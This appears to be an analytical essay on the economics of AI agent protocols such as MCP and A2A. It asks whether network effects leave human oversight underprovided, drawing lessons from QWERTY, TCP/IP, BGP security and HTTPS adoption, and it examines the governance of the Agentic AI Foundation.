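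Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found the Navy study poorly designed and noted signs that Dvorak was involved in it. A later government test found no advantage in retraining. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, also concludes that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient solutions to the problems of their time.

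In another paper, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that ownership and contracts can resolve many network effects. If a better standard would make its users much better off, someone can profit by owning it and paying early adopters to join.

This reply is strongest where users bear the consequences of their own choice. A typist with a bad keyboard loses time, so the typist or an employer has a reason to pay for a better one. But a hotel guest whose card details leak through a weak agent protocol may never have chosen a protocol. A protocol can suit the developers who choose it and still be bad for society as a whole, so the argument about oversight does not depend on who is right about keyboards.

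### Why a market might supply too little oversight

The case for expecting too little oversight from the market has four premises:

1. Most adopters choose a protocol before its risks are well understood.
2. The developers who choose it care mainly about ease.
3. Part of the harm from a badly controlled agent falls on people who had no say in the choice.
4. The winning protocol is hard to replace.

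Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer, made a similar argument about software platforms in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). A vendor trying to dominate a market has to attract developers to build products on its platform, and security checks make those developers' work harder. The vendor therefore benefits from launching with few checks and adding more once it dominates the market, often in a form that leaves the work to users.

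MCP's history partly fits this sequence. The project added authorization only after launch, and *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) dates a version of authorization that companies can manage centrally to June 2026. But the March 2025 release that added authorization also introduced support for remote servers, which need a login more than programs running on the user's own computer do. The maintainers may simply have added authorization because MCP connections began to cross the internet. They also added it within four months of launch, long before MCP became dominant.

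Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 5 billion downloads of MCP's development kits in two years, over 4.5 billion of them in the second. If downloads are any guide, most adoption came after MCP had authorization and after security researchers had begun publishing its flaws, which complicates the premise about early choice. Later adopters had more information but also a stronger reason to disregard it, because most of the tools they wanted were already on MCP.

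There is good evidence that developers value convenience. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) promoted MCP as a single replacement for custom connections to each data source. Astrix Security found that 53% of MCP servers rely on static credentials, such as fixed keys, rather than OAuth tokens that expire. The figure appears in *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, a blog essay that also describes a flaw in an MCP package with more than 437,000 installations.

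Business buyers are the main reason to doubt this premise. A bank won't connect an agent to its accounts without deciding who can use it, so developers who want to sell to the bank have to build in that control. MCP's November 2025 release added support for policy controls in companies' own identity systems, according to Techzine's *Model Context Protocol receives major update on its first anniversary*. The release also simplified how applications register with login servers, which shows that control and ease of use can improve together. If the standard development kits make the safe method the default, developers who take the easiest route will use it too.

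However, businesses pay mainly for controls that protect themselves. A hotel group will want to stop an outsider from using its booking agent. It has less reason to care whether a traveller's agent got the traveller's approval before paying a deposit, unless disputed charges cost it money. People who install an agent at home have no security department to ask for controls on their behalf.

When agents handle payments, a shopper or merchant could lose money to an attack because of a platform operator's choice. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How does agentic commerce work* cites July 2026 research that found 33 protocol vulnerabilities across three agent shopping platforms. The attacks exploited weak verification in the payment process and worked whichever model ran the agent.

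Liebowitz and Margolis would answer that the parties can write contracts. If a platform promises to refund fraudulent orders, it bears the losses from weak verification and will want something better. This works where everyone affected has a contract with someone who controls the software, but it doesn't help a stranger whose personal data was in a file the agent leaked. Ownership is also less useful here than in their examples. Anyone may use MCP without paying, so nobody can charge more for a safer version, although Anthropic sells models and would suffer if MCP got a bad reputation.

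One possible remedy for lock-in is to revise the protocol. Microsoft (2026) describes the July 2026 release of MCP as a return to the protocol's foundations that changes how it works over the web. The market had settled on MCP by then, but the protocol's rules could evidently still change. Developers are tied to whoever maintains the protocol more than to any particular rule in it, and the maintainers could in principle use a revision to tighten oversight.

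The other remedy is a gateway that translates between protocols, a modern form of Honeywell's adapter. A company could then use a safer protocol and still reach everyone on the popular one. Translation works well for a room request, which both protocols would be able to express, but badly for a safeguard that only one of them has. If the safer protocol requires a signed approval and the popular one has no place for it, the gateway has to refuse the request, let it through without approval, or sign an approval itself.

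### A numerical example

An invented example shows how the premises interact. Developers choose in turn between a lean protocol and a safer one, and each gains 1 for every developer that has already adopted the protocol it chooses. The safer protocol costs a developer 10 more than the lean one and prevents 30 in harm, of which 6 would have fallen on the developer and 24 on other people.

Let L be the number of developers already using the lean protocol and S the number already using the safer one. The next developer compares

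lean: L

safer: S − 10 + 6 = S − 4

and chooses the safer protocol only if it already leads by more than 4 adopters. (Ties go to the lean one.) The first developer faces a choice between 0 and −4 and picks the lean protocol. The second compares 1 with −4, the third compares 2 with −4, and the safer protocol never gets started. With networks of equal size, though, society would gain 30 − 10 = 20 each time a developer chose it.

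Suppose a law or a contract makes developers bear 15 of the harm. The safer protocol is then worth S + 5, and developers choose it unless it trails by 5 or more. The first developer picks it, and the network effect now makes it more attractive to later developers. The table shows the result for four levels of responsibility.

| Harm the developer bears, out of 30 | First developer's choice | When a later developer chooses the safer protocol |
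|---|---|---|
| 6 | Lean | It leads by 5 or more |
| 11 | Safer | It is level or ahead |
| 15 | Safer | It leads, is level or trails by 4 at most |
| 30 | Safer | It leads, is level or trails by 19 at most |

The last row shows why timing matters. Once the lean protocol is 20 adopters ahead, the next developer won't choose the safer one even if held fully responsible for the harm. Society wouldn't gain if that developer switched alone either, because the lost connections would be worth at least as much as the 20 in harm avoided. Society gains only if many developers switch together, which is the coordination problem that Farrell and Saloner described.

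So far the developers have all been identical, so the outcome is certain from the start. Arthur's model has two types of adopter who arrive in random order. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, shows that each type abandons its natural preference once the other technology's lead reaches a threshold. Suppose half of all developers bear 6 of the harm and the other half bear 15, perhaps because they sell to banks. While neither protocol leads by 5, each developer follows their own preference. Once one protocol leads by 5, every later developer chooses it.

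If each choice is equally likely to go either way, the safer protocol's chance of winning is (d + 5)/10, where d is its current lead. From a level start, it wins half the time and the contest takes 25 choices on average. If the lean protocol begins three adopters ahead, d is −3 and the safer protocol's chance drops to 20%. The mix of customers matters just as much. If 60% of developers bear 15, the safer protocol wins about 88% of the time from a level start and about 57% of the time from three behind. Demanding business buyers could therefore decide the outcome, but only if enough of them arrive before either protocol leads by 5.

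A perfect gateway would give every developer access to both networks, so L and S would no longer affect the choice and neither protocol would benefit from a head start. Developers who bear 15 would choose the safer protocol however late they arrived. Those who bear 6 would still choose the lean one, because it would save them 4 and the gateway wouldn't make them bear the harm that falls on others.

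Two of the example's assumptions favour the pessimistic conclusion. The first is that every adopter adds the same value, whereas Katz and Shapiro assume that later adopters add less. If adopters after the tenth added nothing, a developer who bore 21 or more of the harm would choose the safer protocol at any stage. The second is that the safeguards work. If people approve every prompt without reading it, the extra cost of 10 might prevent only 8 of harm, and the lean protocol would be the right choice for everyone.

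### Adoption so far

On 26 March 2025, four months after MCP launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would support MCP across its products. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* treats this as the moment when the contest was nearly over. OpenAI added MCP to its kit for building agents in March, and to its other developer products and ChatGPT by September.

OpenAI had reason to adopt MCP because developers were already building tools for it, and connected tools were the network that mattered here. Katz and Shapiro's model might have suggested that OpenAI would resist, since it had the better-known product and Anthropic had more to gain from compatibility. MCP was published for anyone to use, so OpenAI could adopt it without negotiating, as a firm can build an adapter alone. The two companies also compete mainly on their models, and tools that work with both make each company's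 models more useful.

Monthly downloads of MCP's development kits rose from more than 90 million in November 2025 to more than 700 million in November 2026, according to Soria Parra and Delimarsky. They had passed 400 million by the time of Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*. These figures don't count developers, because automated systems download the same kit again whenever they rebuild a program. But use is clearly growing by other measures too. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level. It doesn't give the number of calls, so the January level may have been small, but it does show that customers of Anthropic's main rival generate MCP traffic.

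Ten MCP servers accounted for about 65% of all measured installs in December 2026, according to *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* from AgentMarketIndex, a small tracking site. The site listed 78,140 servers and had install counts for 24,806 of them. The count leaves out servers that users reach over the web without installing anything. If the count is roughly right, a handful of server owners could make an approval check common by requiring it together, unlike the many small adopters Arthur describes.

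A2A followed in April 2025 with more than 50 partner organisations and had more than 150 by July. IBM decided to merge its Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) into A2A, which gave IBM engineers a place on A2A's steering committee. This fits well with the theory that a firm with a small network gains more by joining the larger one than by holding out, although A2A's move to a foundation may also have reassured IBM.

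Long partner lists can help a protocol by shaping expectations, but they are weak evidence of use. In *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, Edwards (2026) compared announcements with downloads and development activity as of 19 November 2026 and found that heavily announced specifications were often not widely used. Edwards still concludes that communication between agents has largely converged on A2A, and tool access on MCP.

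The evidence supports the theory of tipping better than the argument about oversight. Testing the oversight argument would require a case in which developers rejected a safer protocol for an easier one that did the same job, and neither contest is a clean example. ACP scored one point higher than A2A in Kang and Diponegoro's assessment, but not for anything that helps a person stop an agent, so human oversight did not obviously suffer when ACP disappeared.

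Counts of known software flaws don't settle the question either. Boysel (2026), in *Agentic AI Momentum Report*, tracked 116 open-source agent projects for the Agentic AI Foundation. Their unpatched vulnerabilities grew about 2.6-fold between December 2025 and June 2026, to roughly 9,200, as one would expect if developers put features first. Protocol projects had the lowest average of any group. That is evidence against the idea that the winning protocols are carelessly built, but a vulnerability count covers only defects in code, so a protocol with no rule on human approval could still have a count of zero.

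### Rivals or layers

New protocols kept appearing in 2026. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists several and quotes the Forrester analyst David Mooter, who describes a "land grab" by organisations each staking out a position. Whether this means the market has failed to converge depends on whether the protocols do the same job. If two protocols do, they are substitutes and one will probably fade, but if they do different jobs, they are complements and the success of one can help the other.

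| Job | Protocols or projects | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching tools and data | MCP | Largely converged |
| Delegating work between agents | A2A, Agent Network Protocol | Largely converged on A2A |
| Finding tools and agents | Agentic Resource Discovery, AID, AGNTCY | Unsettled |
| Proving who an agent is and whom it acts for | Web Bot Auth, KYA-OS and others | Unsettled |
| Paying | AP2, Agentic Commerce Protocol | Several entrants |

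Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) mainly complements MCP and A2A. The *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026), still marked as a proposal in August, defines a way to describe MCP tools, A2A agents and other services so that search engines can index them. In the Lisbon example, the travel company's agent could search for hotels in the city, choose an A2A agent from the results and contact it over A2A. Such an index becomes more useful as MCP and A2A connect more agents.

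ARD competes with other ways of finding agents. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* (2026) reported in April that no single protocol had prevailed. Agent Community maintains one of the contenders, AID. Discovery matters for oversight because whoever runs the search decides what agents find. ARD lets a search service consider compliance metadata and a publisher's identity. A service could use these to rank agents without approval controls lower or exclude them. It could also favour its owner's products. Branscombe suggests that this kind of influence over what is easy to find helps explain why so many firms want their own discovery protocol.

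The boundary between MCP and A2A is also moving. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announces that long-running tasks and questions to the user are generally available in Claude, and says that Claude can now work with an MCP server more as it would with another agent, including by delegating to it. A developer who already uses MCP might then see no need for A2A. The two would become partial substitutes, and the network effect would favour MCP, which is larger.

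Moving delegation from A2A to MCP would affect people's ability to intervene. A2A's core specification includes a pause for authorization, while MCP's long-running tasks are an extension, so a pause for approval could become optional without anyone deciding that it should.

Convergence has been slowest on identity. Edwards finds many competing ways to verify who an agent is and what authority it has, with no clear winner. The most widely used is Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, which shows which agent is making a request but not who the agent acts for or what that person allowed. Edwards runs two digital identity companies and has an interest in the problem remaining open. Even so, the pattern fits the argument about underprovision. Developers quickly agreed on how to connect agents, which benefits all of them, but have been slower to agree on how to hold someone responsible for what agents do.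 A less pessimistic explanation is that delegated authority is harder to standardise, since it has to work across companies with different login systems and contracts.

A market can also agree on a name but not on the details. The same USB-C plug may carry very different speeds and amounts of power. Many companies copied OpenAI's interface for chat models, but the programmer Simon Willison, quoted in InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol*, complains of dozens of slightly incompatible versions. He would like a written specification with tests. MCP already has both, but its extensions carry a similar risk. If two products support MCP but only one supports a given approval feature, they will work together without it.

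### TCP/IP against OSI

The usual historical comparison is the contest over how computers should exchange data. TCP/IP, the protocols that run the internet, competed with Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), whose model ISO published in 1983. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* describes OSI as the more rigorous design. Governments also backed OSI. In August 1988 the US Commerce Department published a requirement to buy OSI products, enforced from 1990, and European governments adopted similar policies. TCP/IP had working software that came free with a popular version of Unix, and by 1994 it had clearly won.

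The essay concludes that the standard that ships first and gains users before others can catch up usually wins. MCP fits this pattern, since its developers released usable code along with the specification, and companies built thousands of servers before any standards body could have finished a competing text. OSI's defeat also suggests that a government purchasing rule achieves little if the required products are late or expensive.

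The comparison is less useful as a story about markets, because the US government gave TCP/IP its early network, while nobody ordered OpenAI to adopt MCP. The Defense Department paid for the development of TCP/IP and required the computers on its ARPANET network to switch to it at the start of 1983. Later government orders failed to do the same for OSI.

TCP/IP and OSI were substitutes, designed to do much the same work, while MCP and A2A began as complements. TCP/IP spread as many universities, laboratories and equipment makers each decided to adopt it. A few companies control the most popular AI assistants, so one company's decision can bring a protocol millions of users at once. That should make the market converge on agent protocols faster, but it should also make coordinated change easier, because far fewer parties need to agree.

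TCP/IP beat OSI largely because OSI's committees were slow and good implementations were scarce. It is hard to find evidence that buyers rejected OSI to avoid its security features. The contest supports the claim that early working code attracts a network of users, but it offers little evidence about whether developers will refuse to pay for protection that mostly benefits others.

The internet's experience with security is also only a partial guide. TCP/IP's original core did not encrypt messages or prove who had sent them, and engineers later added separate protocols for both. Two computers could start encrypting their traffic as soon as their owners agreed, without waiting for the rest of the internet. Human approval is harder to prove this way, because the hotel would still depend on the application on the traveller's side to produce accurate evidence.

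## Adding safety requirements after a protocol has spread

Encryption on the web was optional for two decades and is now close to universal, so people who are content to leave human oversight optional in agent protocols for now can cite it as a precedent. Those who think the chance to require it will pass can cite internet routing, where engineers have spent about as long trying to add basic security checks and have only partly succeeded.

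Adopting a late requirement takes time and money and can break existing connections. Designers ease the change through backward compatibility, which lets software using the new version work with software using the old one. But compatibility can defeat a safeguard. If a hotel's agent still accepts bookings without a signed approval, a careless travel company can keep leaving it out. The hotel could reject those bookings, but it would then lose the business of every travel company that hasn't upgraded.

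Some safeguards also have a first-mover problem because they protect an adopter only once others adopt them too. For example, signed approvals help neither a travel company nor a hotel unless the travel company signs them and the hotel checks them. By contrast, a travel company that sets a spending limit on its own agent benefits immediately, even if no other company does the same.

### Internet routing

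The internet consists of more than 75,000 networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which addresses they can reach. BGP itself cannot check whether these announcements are true. APNIC's *BGPsec* (2025), which the Dutch research group SIDN Labs wrote for the Asia-Pacific internet registry's blog, describes two ways to exploit this. A network can announce addresses that belong to somebody else, or forge the path to them. Either can divert traffic to a network that reads or discards it.

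The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), whose design dates from 2012, guards against the first trick. Whoever holds a block of addresses signs a record stating which network may announce it. Other networks download these records and use them when deciding which routes to accept, as *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) explains. BGPsec guards against forged paths. Each router signs an announcement before passing it on, and the signature covers the addresses, the next network and all earlier signatures.

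RPKI spread slowly at first, then faster. According to *RPKI* (2024), most of the software was still at the research stage when the regional registries began promoting it in 2018. That year Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, announced full support for checking the signed records. By 2024, twelve years after the design, these records covered more than half of IPv4 routes. The network operator Hurricane Electric counted 67.4% coverage on 29 June 2026, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*.

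APNIC's *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025) warns that signed records give limited practical protection unless other networks check them. Coverage in Indonesia rose from 66% to more than 90% in three months of 2025, but early in 2026 APNIC put checking at 26.6% worldwide, with 61.3% in the North American registry's region and 13.2% in its own. The largest carriers make up for some of this gap by refusing to pass on invalid routes. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, from the North American network operators' group NANOG, attributes the sharp fall in the spread of such routes mainly to the biggest backbone providers.

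BGPsec became a standard in 2017, and eight years later no network used it in production. Its signing and checking put an extra load on routers, and testers at SIDN Labs knew of no hardware router that supported it. They tried five software versions instead, and one crashed when it received a message from another. None of the five regional registries' hosted services could yet publish the certificates that BGPsec routers need.

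The first-mover problem is also much worse for BGPsec than for RPKI. When a signed path reaches a router that doesn't support BGPsec, the router drops the signatures, according to APNIC's *BGP topics from IETF 126* (2026). Suppose a share s of networks support it, scattered at random, and a route crosses four networks. The signatures survive only if all four support it, which has a probability of

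s × s × s × s = s⁴

If half of all networks took part, only about 6% of such routes would be protected from end to end. Protecting half of them would require about 84% adoption. By contrast, an RPKI record helps at every network that checks it, even if that network's neighbours do not. The formula underestimates protection where adopters are clustered, since two neighbours that both adopt BGPsec can protect the routes they exchange directly.

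Engineers are now trying a third method, ASPA, in which each network publishes a signed list of its upstream providers. It doesn't require every router on a path to pass signatures along. But APNIC (2026) reports that only about 0.5% of networks had published a list in early 2026. By July, the specification was still a draft after ten years and 27 versions. Partial adoption causes trouble here too, because a missing entry may mean either that two networks have no such relationship or that one of them hasn't published a list.

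The need for backward compatibility contributed to the delay. The IETF group that designed RPKI was not allowed to change BGP, so it built a separate system for distributing the signed records, and that system has repeatedly had scaling problems. APNIC's conference report calls the more recent additions "just messy". It also notes that BGP has thrived for over thirty years without a substantial security framework, which helps explain why network operators feel little urgency.

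In agent protocols, a signed agent card works like an RPKI record, since any client that checks it benefits. A signed approval that has to pass from the traveller's agent to a booking agent and then to a payment agent works like BGPsec, because an agent in the middle that doesn't recognise the approval may drop it.

### Encryption on the web

HTTPS encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. It had existed since the 1990s, but only 39% of page loads used it when Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate service, started in 2015. A site needs a certificate to offer HTTPS. According to slides by Let's Encrypt (2025), certificates were often expensive, getting one was mostly a complex manual process, and many people weren't convinced they needed one.

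Engineers at the IETF were then finishing HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's basic protocol. It was based on an earlier protocol, SPDY, whose implementations already required encryption. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance strengthened the case for keeping that requirement. *Strengthening HTTP* (Nottingham, 2014), written by the working group's chair, describes strong agreement that the web needed more encryption but no agreement on whether the standard should require it. A requirement would have stopped companies that made proxies and firewalls from inspecting traffic. Nottingham considered this a political choice that the IETF's methods could not settle, and expected opponents of a requirement to stay on the old version or create a rival.

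The developer's blog daniel.haxx.se (2015) lists other objections, including the burden on small devices, the price of certificates and distrust of the companies that issue them. The approved text left encryption optional but set strict rules for anyone who used it, such as a minimum version of the encryption protocol.

The browser makers then settled the matter themselves. Developers of Firefox and Chrome said they would support HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections, and in March 2015 no publicly released browser supported it without encryption. The blog called encryption "mandatory in effect". A site could keep using the old protocol without a certificate, but it needed one to use the faster HTTP/2.

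Let's Encrypt made that easy by issuing certificates free and automatically. The share of Chrome page loads using HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). ISRG, Let's Encrypt's parent organisation, uses Firefox data and reports a smaller rise, from below 30% to about 80% worldwide in roughly five years, with little change since. HTTP/2, free certificates and browser warnings all arrived in the same few years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. In *A Note from our Executive Director*, Aas (2025) claims a leading role for Let's Encrypt but not all the credit.

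Chrome's warnings became stronger as HTTPS spread. For years the browser labelled unencrypted pages "Not Secure". DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), who work on Chrome, explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the label wasn't enough because users may not notice it, it never appears on a page that instantly redirects to another, and it appears only after the data has been exposed. Since October 2026, Chrome has by default asked all users for permission before opening a public site without encryption.

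The Chrome team could do this only because most sites had already switched. In a trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week. In 2015, the same rule would have applied to more than half of all page loads, and people would probably have learned to click through the warnings. The team introduced the rule in stages, starting with an optional setting in 2022, then extending it to more than a billion users of a high-protection mode in April 2026, and finally to everyone.

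Browser makers can now move much faster. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome will stop trusting one widely used type of certificate authority key from 15 March 2027, to speed up the move to encryption that can resist quantum computers. Sites that depend on such a key have 102 days from the announcement to replace their certificates before visitors see a full-page warning.

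### Conditions for a late requirement

| | Web encryption | RPKI | BGPsec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeepers | A few browser makers | The largest backbone carriers | None |
| Can users see a failure? | Yes, the browser warns them | Rarely; they see only an outage | Rarely |
| Cost | Low once certificates were free | Low to sign, higher to check | High; routers need new software and more processing power |
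| Benefit to early adopters | Immediate, for a site's own visitors | Partial | Very small |
| Deployment | 95–99% of Chrome page loads around 2020 | 67% of routes signed in June 2026; checking at 26.6% early that year | No production use in May 2025 |

Web encryption after 2015 had all of these conditions in its favour and BGPsec had almost none, so comparing them can't show which condition matters most. HTTPS before 2015 is more informative because early adopters already benefited, but fewer than half of page loads used it until the cost fell and browser makers acted.

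Some safeguards for agents are likely to be easier to add late than others. Narrow permissions and revocable tokens help whoever adopts them straight away, so firms can add them without waiting for anybody else. Confirmation prompts don't need cooperation between firms either, because the application that runs the agent can ask its own user. But a traveller whose agent never asks before paying a deposit sees a convenient product, with nothing like a browser warning to show that a safeguard is missing. Signed approvals passed between firms are likely to be the hardest to add late, because they share BGPsec's first-mover problem and users can't see when they are missing.

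### Who could refuse a non-conforming agent

Model providers are the nearest equivalent to browser makers, because they run the most popular assistants and decide which tools to list in their directories. Anthropic has already made one optional part of MCP compulsory for servers listed in its directory. The protocol lets a server attach annotations to its tools, such as a hint that a tool only reads data or that it may destroy something. *Deep Dive* (Dumbris, 2026), whose author develops an MCP proxy, describes these annotations as optional hints that most servers skip. But Anthropic immediately rejects any submitted server that has a tool without them, and missing annotations account for 30% of its rejections.

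OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* similarly require developers to verify their identity and to state explicitly whether each tool is read-only, is destructive, or reaches public or open-ended destinations. OpenAI enforces these requirements. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a post on the company's forum, a developer quotes a rejection notice citing annotations that didn't match the tools' behaviour and a developer name that didn't match the verified one.

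According to Anthropic's review criteria, Claude can run a tool annotated as read-only without asking for confirmation each time, but it always prompts the user for one annotated as destructive. Anthropic also rejects any tool that can both read and change data, so developers have to split it up. For tools in this directory, Anthropic has therefore gone further than the MCP specification, which only recommends that a person be able to deny tool calls.

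The scheme has gaps. Developers label their own tools, so a tool that deletes files could be labeled read-only and run without a prompt. Anthropic scans every submission automatically, but its reviewers test each tool only if an automated assessment escalates the listing to "Verified" review. People on paid plans can also connect servers that aren't in the directory. OpenAI tells developers that annotations do not replace human confirmation for irreversible actions. Anthropic's 30% is a share of an undisclosed total, so it doesn't show how many servers the company has turned away.

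These refusals also apply only to servers. The host application controls the consent screen, and the largest hosts are made by the same companies that run the directories. Anthropic can require a prompt inside Claude, but it can't require one in an agent that a travel company builds for itself. The hotel's server could refuse to deal with that agent, but it would first need evidence of how the agent handles approvals, which brings back the first-mover problem.

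Neither company accepts tools that transfer money into its directory, and OpenAI tells most sellers to send shoppers to the sellers' own websites to pay, so that a person completes the purchase. These restrictions are an effective form of containment, though the companies may also have commercial reasons for them. They will be harder to maintain as agents begin to make purchases by themselves.

At that point payment networks would be well placed to act, since they could decline transactions without proof of approval and already impose security rules on merchants by contract. A cloud platform could block non-conforming servers at its gateway, and a tool registry could leave them out of its search results. But the clearest evidence of actual refusals comes from the two model providers.

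### The risk of acting too early

A requirement can also come too soon and tie everyone to a poor design. MCP's sessions show how this might have happened. Under the November 2025 version, a client began with a handshake, and the server could then open a session to keep data about the client between requests. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) compares this with the July 2026 version, in which each request carries everything the server needs. The maintainers removed sessions because they made large services awkward to run. Every request in a session had to reach the same machine, or all the machines had to share a store of session data.

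If a regulator had required in 2025 that every human approval be tied to an MCP session, the rule would have seemed a sensible way to stop an agent from reusing an old approval. A few months later, it would have forced MCP's maintainers to keep sessions or break the law.

Some controls disappeared along with sessions. Clients can no longer ask a server for a list of running tasks, because without a session the server cannot safely limit the list to the right client. Servers have also lost the session timeout. In *MCP in production*, Kearns (2026) tells developers to set their own expiry dates and to check on every call that, for example, a shopping cart belongs to the user whose agent is asking for it. He writes that such operational questions are "easier to answer early than to retrofit".

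The same episode is also good evidence for waiting. MCP was already in very wide use when its maintainers replaced a central part of it, and they did this faster than any router manufacturer has had to move for BGPsec. They froze the text on 21 May 2026 and published it on 28 July. By the end of July the main development kits supported it, although servers that relied on sessions still needed migration work.

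However, the operators who had to do this work also benefited, since their services became simpler to run. They would gain much less from a compulsory approval check. The maintainers of Model Context Protocol have also said that they don't intend breaking changes to be the norm, and they adopted a policy to prevent them. A feature must now be marked as deprecated for at least twelve months before anyone can remove it, and removal takes a separate proposal. The twelve months start with the release of the version that first marks the feature, and any replacement the maintainers name must already be in force by then. Zuplo, which sells gateway software, points out that sessions had no such protection and that the July release deleted them outright.

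The policy covers rules of behaviour as well as technical features, so it could help or hinder oversight. If the maintainers put a strong approval rule into the core, a later majority could not quietly drop it in the next release. But an unsafe feature would also get a year's notice before removal, more than three times what Google gave website owners in December. The policy has a ninety-day exception for removals on security grounds, but it isn't clear that a lack of human oversight would count. The maintainers' register of deprecated features shows no removals under the policy so far, so nobody knows how strictly they will apply it.

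Gatekeepers can require a change before the protocol makes it mandatory. MCP's older method of sending messages over the web has been deprecated since March 2025 but is still in the register. Anthropic already requires the replacement in its guidance for directory applicants, although its formal policy still allows the old method.

Agents may also cope with change better than routers do. API Evangelist (2026) discusses the suggestion that changing a tool need not break anything when a model is using it, because the model can work out what has changed, as a person does with a redesigned website. API Evangelist argues that the easy answers on both sides are wrong. A model can probably handle a renamed tool, but it can't produce a signed approval if its host has no code for signing one.

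MCP's maintainers are gradually introducing a security check on a value called iss, which identifies the login server behind a response. Since July 2026, clients have had to check the value if it is present. In a future version they will have to reject responses that omit it, and the maintainers have asked login servers to start sending it now. Signed approvals could be introduced the same way. Developers would first agree on a format, then systems would have to check any approval they receive, and finally they would have to refuse requests without one. This would avoid fixing the details before anyone had tried them, and it would give early adopters others to exchange approvals with. It would also need a deadline. Chrome's developers announced the month of their new default a year ahead, whereas MCP's maintainers announced the stricter iss check without a date.

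## Convergence through industry consortia

For firms to exchange signed approvals, someone would have to choose a format and set a deadline for many competitors at once. An industry consortium is an obvious candidate, and the main agent protocols already share one, the Agentic AI Foundation. Its documents show who could make these decisions. Economic theory and the history of card payments help us judge whether they would.

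### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025 with projects from three co-founders. Anthropic contributed MCP, the payments company Block contributed goose, a program for running agents on a user's own machine, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents. InfoQ reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft joined them as top-tier members. By October 2026 the foundation hosted ten projects, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026). One of the newest is Open Responses, OpenAI's common format for calling models from different providers, which partly addresses Willison's complaint about incompatible copies.

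A2A moved to the foundation from the Linux Foundation's wider portfolio in August 2026. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) lists it as a Growth-stage project, the middle of three stages. The parent organisation is the same as before, so A2A's ownership changed little. But one board now oversees funding and membership for both MCP and A2A, so the foundation would be a natural place to start developing an approval format that works across both protocols.

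In October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation listed membership dues that varied by tier and were up to $20,000 higher for companies that had not yet joined the Linux Foundation.

| Tier | Dues | Formal power |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000; limited to eight members | A guaranteed seat each on the governing board, and one each on the technical committee |
| Gold | $200,000 | Nominating and electing candidates for a shared board seat |
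| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | Joining and chairing working groups; nominating people to committees |
| Associate | Free, for approved non-profits, universities and governments | No vote and no board seat |

These terms drew criticism as soon as the foundation opened. On a W3C mailing list, Melvin Carvalho wrote that it looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied that the W3C and the Eclipse Foundation charge fees too, mostly to pay their staff. The fees are ordinary for a software foundation, but $350,000 bought a guaranteed board seat, and those seats are no longer for sale.

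The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board*, a roster from mid-2026, lists AWS as chair, Google as treasurer and Shopify as the representative of the Gold members. Block is not listed, but it is on the technical committee, which Anthropic chairs and Microsoft co-chairs. That committee reviews applications from new projects. A project needs the votes of an absolute majority of the committee, at least five of its eight members, and then the board's approval.

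The foundation could make safeguards a condition of admission, but so far it judges projects on other criteria. In September 2026 it added an entry stage called Sandbox for young projects. Surtani (2026), the foundation's chief technology officer, explains in *Catch Them Early* that the committee judges projects at every stage on adoption, community and commitment to the foundation. He argues for admitting projects while governance (how a project makes decisions) is easy to set up, because it is hard to add later. The same reasoning would apply to a rule on human approval, but none of the three criteria covers such a rule.

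### Who belongs and who votes

The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 305 members on 22 October 2026, up from 146 in February. Most are companies. Banks and payment firms are well represented. American Express and JPMorgan Chase joined as Gold members in February, Visa and Wells Fargo in August, and Royal Bank of Canada in October.

Announcements in May and October together name 30 Associates. Eight are universities, and six are government bodies or national laboratories, including the US Army, the government of New South Wales and NIST, the American standards and measurement agency. The other 16 are software foundations, trade associations and charities. Consumer Reports is the best-known consumer group among them, and Mozilla is also an Associate.

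None of these 30 has a vote. A non-profit can gain more influence by paying for membership. The Gates Foundation is a Gold member and can take part in choosing the shared board representative. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, is a Silver member, so it can join or chair a working group and nominate people to committees, but it gets no board seat. Governments therefore have no vote, and civil society and safety researchers have only a small say in choosing one of the nine board members.

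Working groups are more open. The board set up seven in February 2026, on subjects including security, agentic commerce and regulatory alignment. Nalley describes the identity and trust group's task as enabling agents to act autonomously while keeping a human in the loop, which is close to the oversight question. The groups send proposals to the board and the technical committee, but neither body can order MCP's maintainers to adopt them.

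### How a proposal becomes part of MCP

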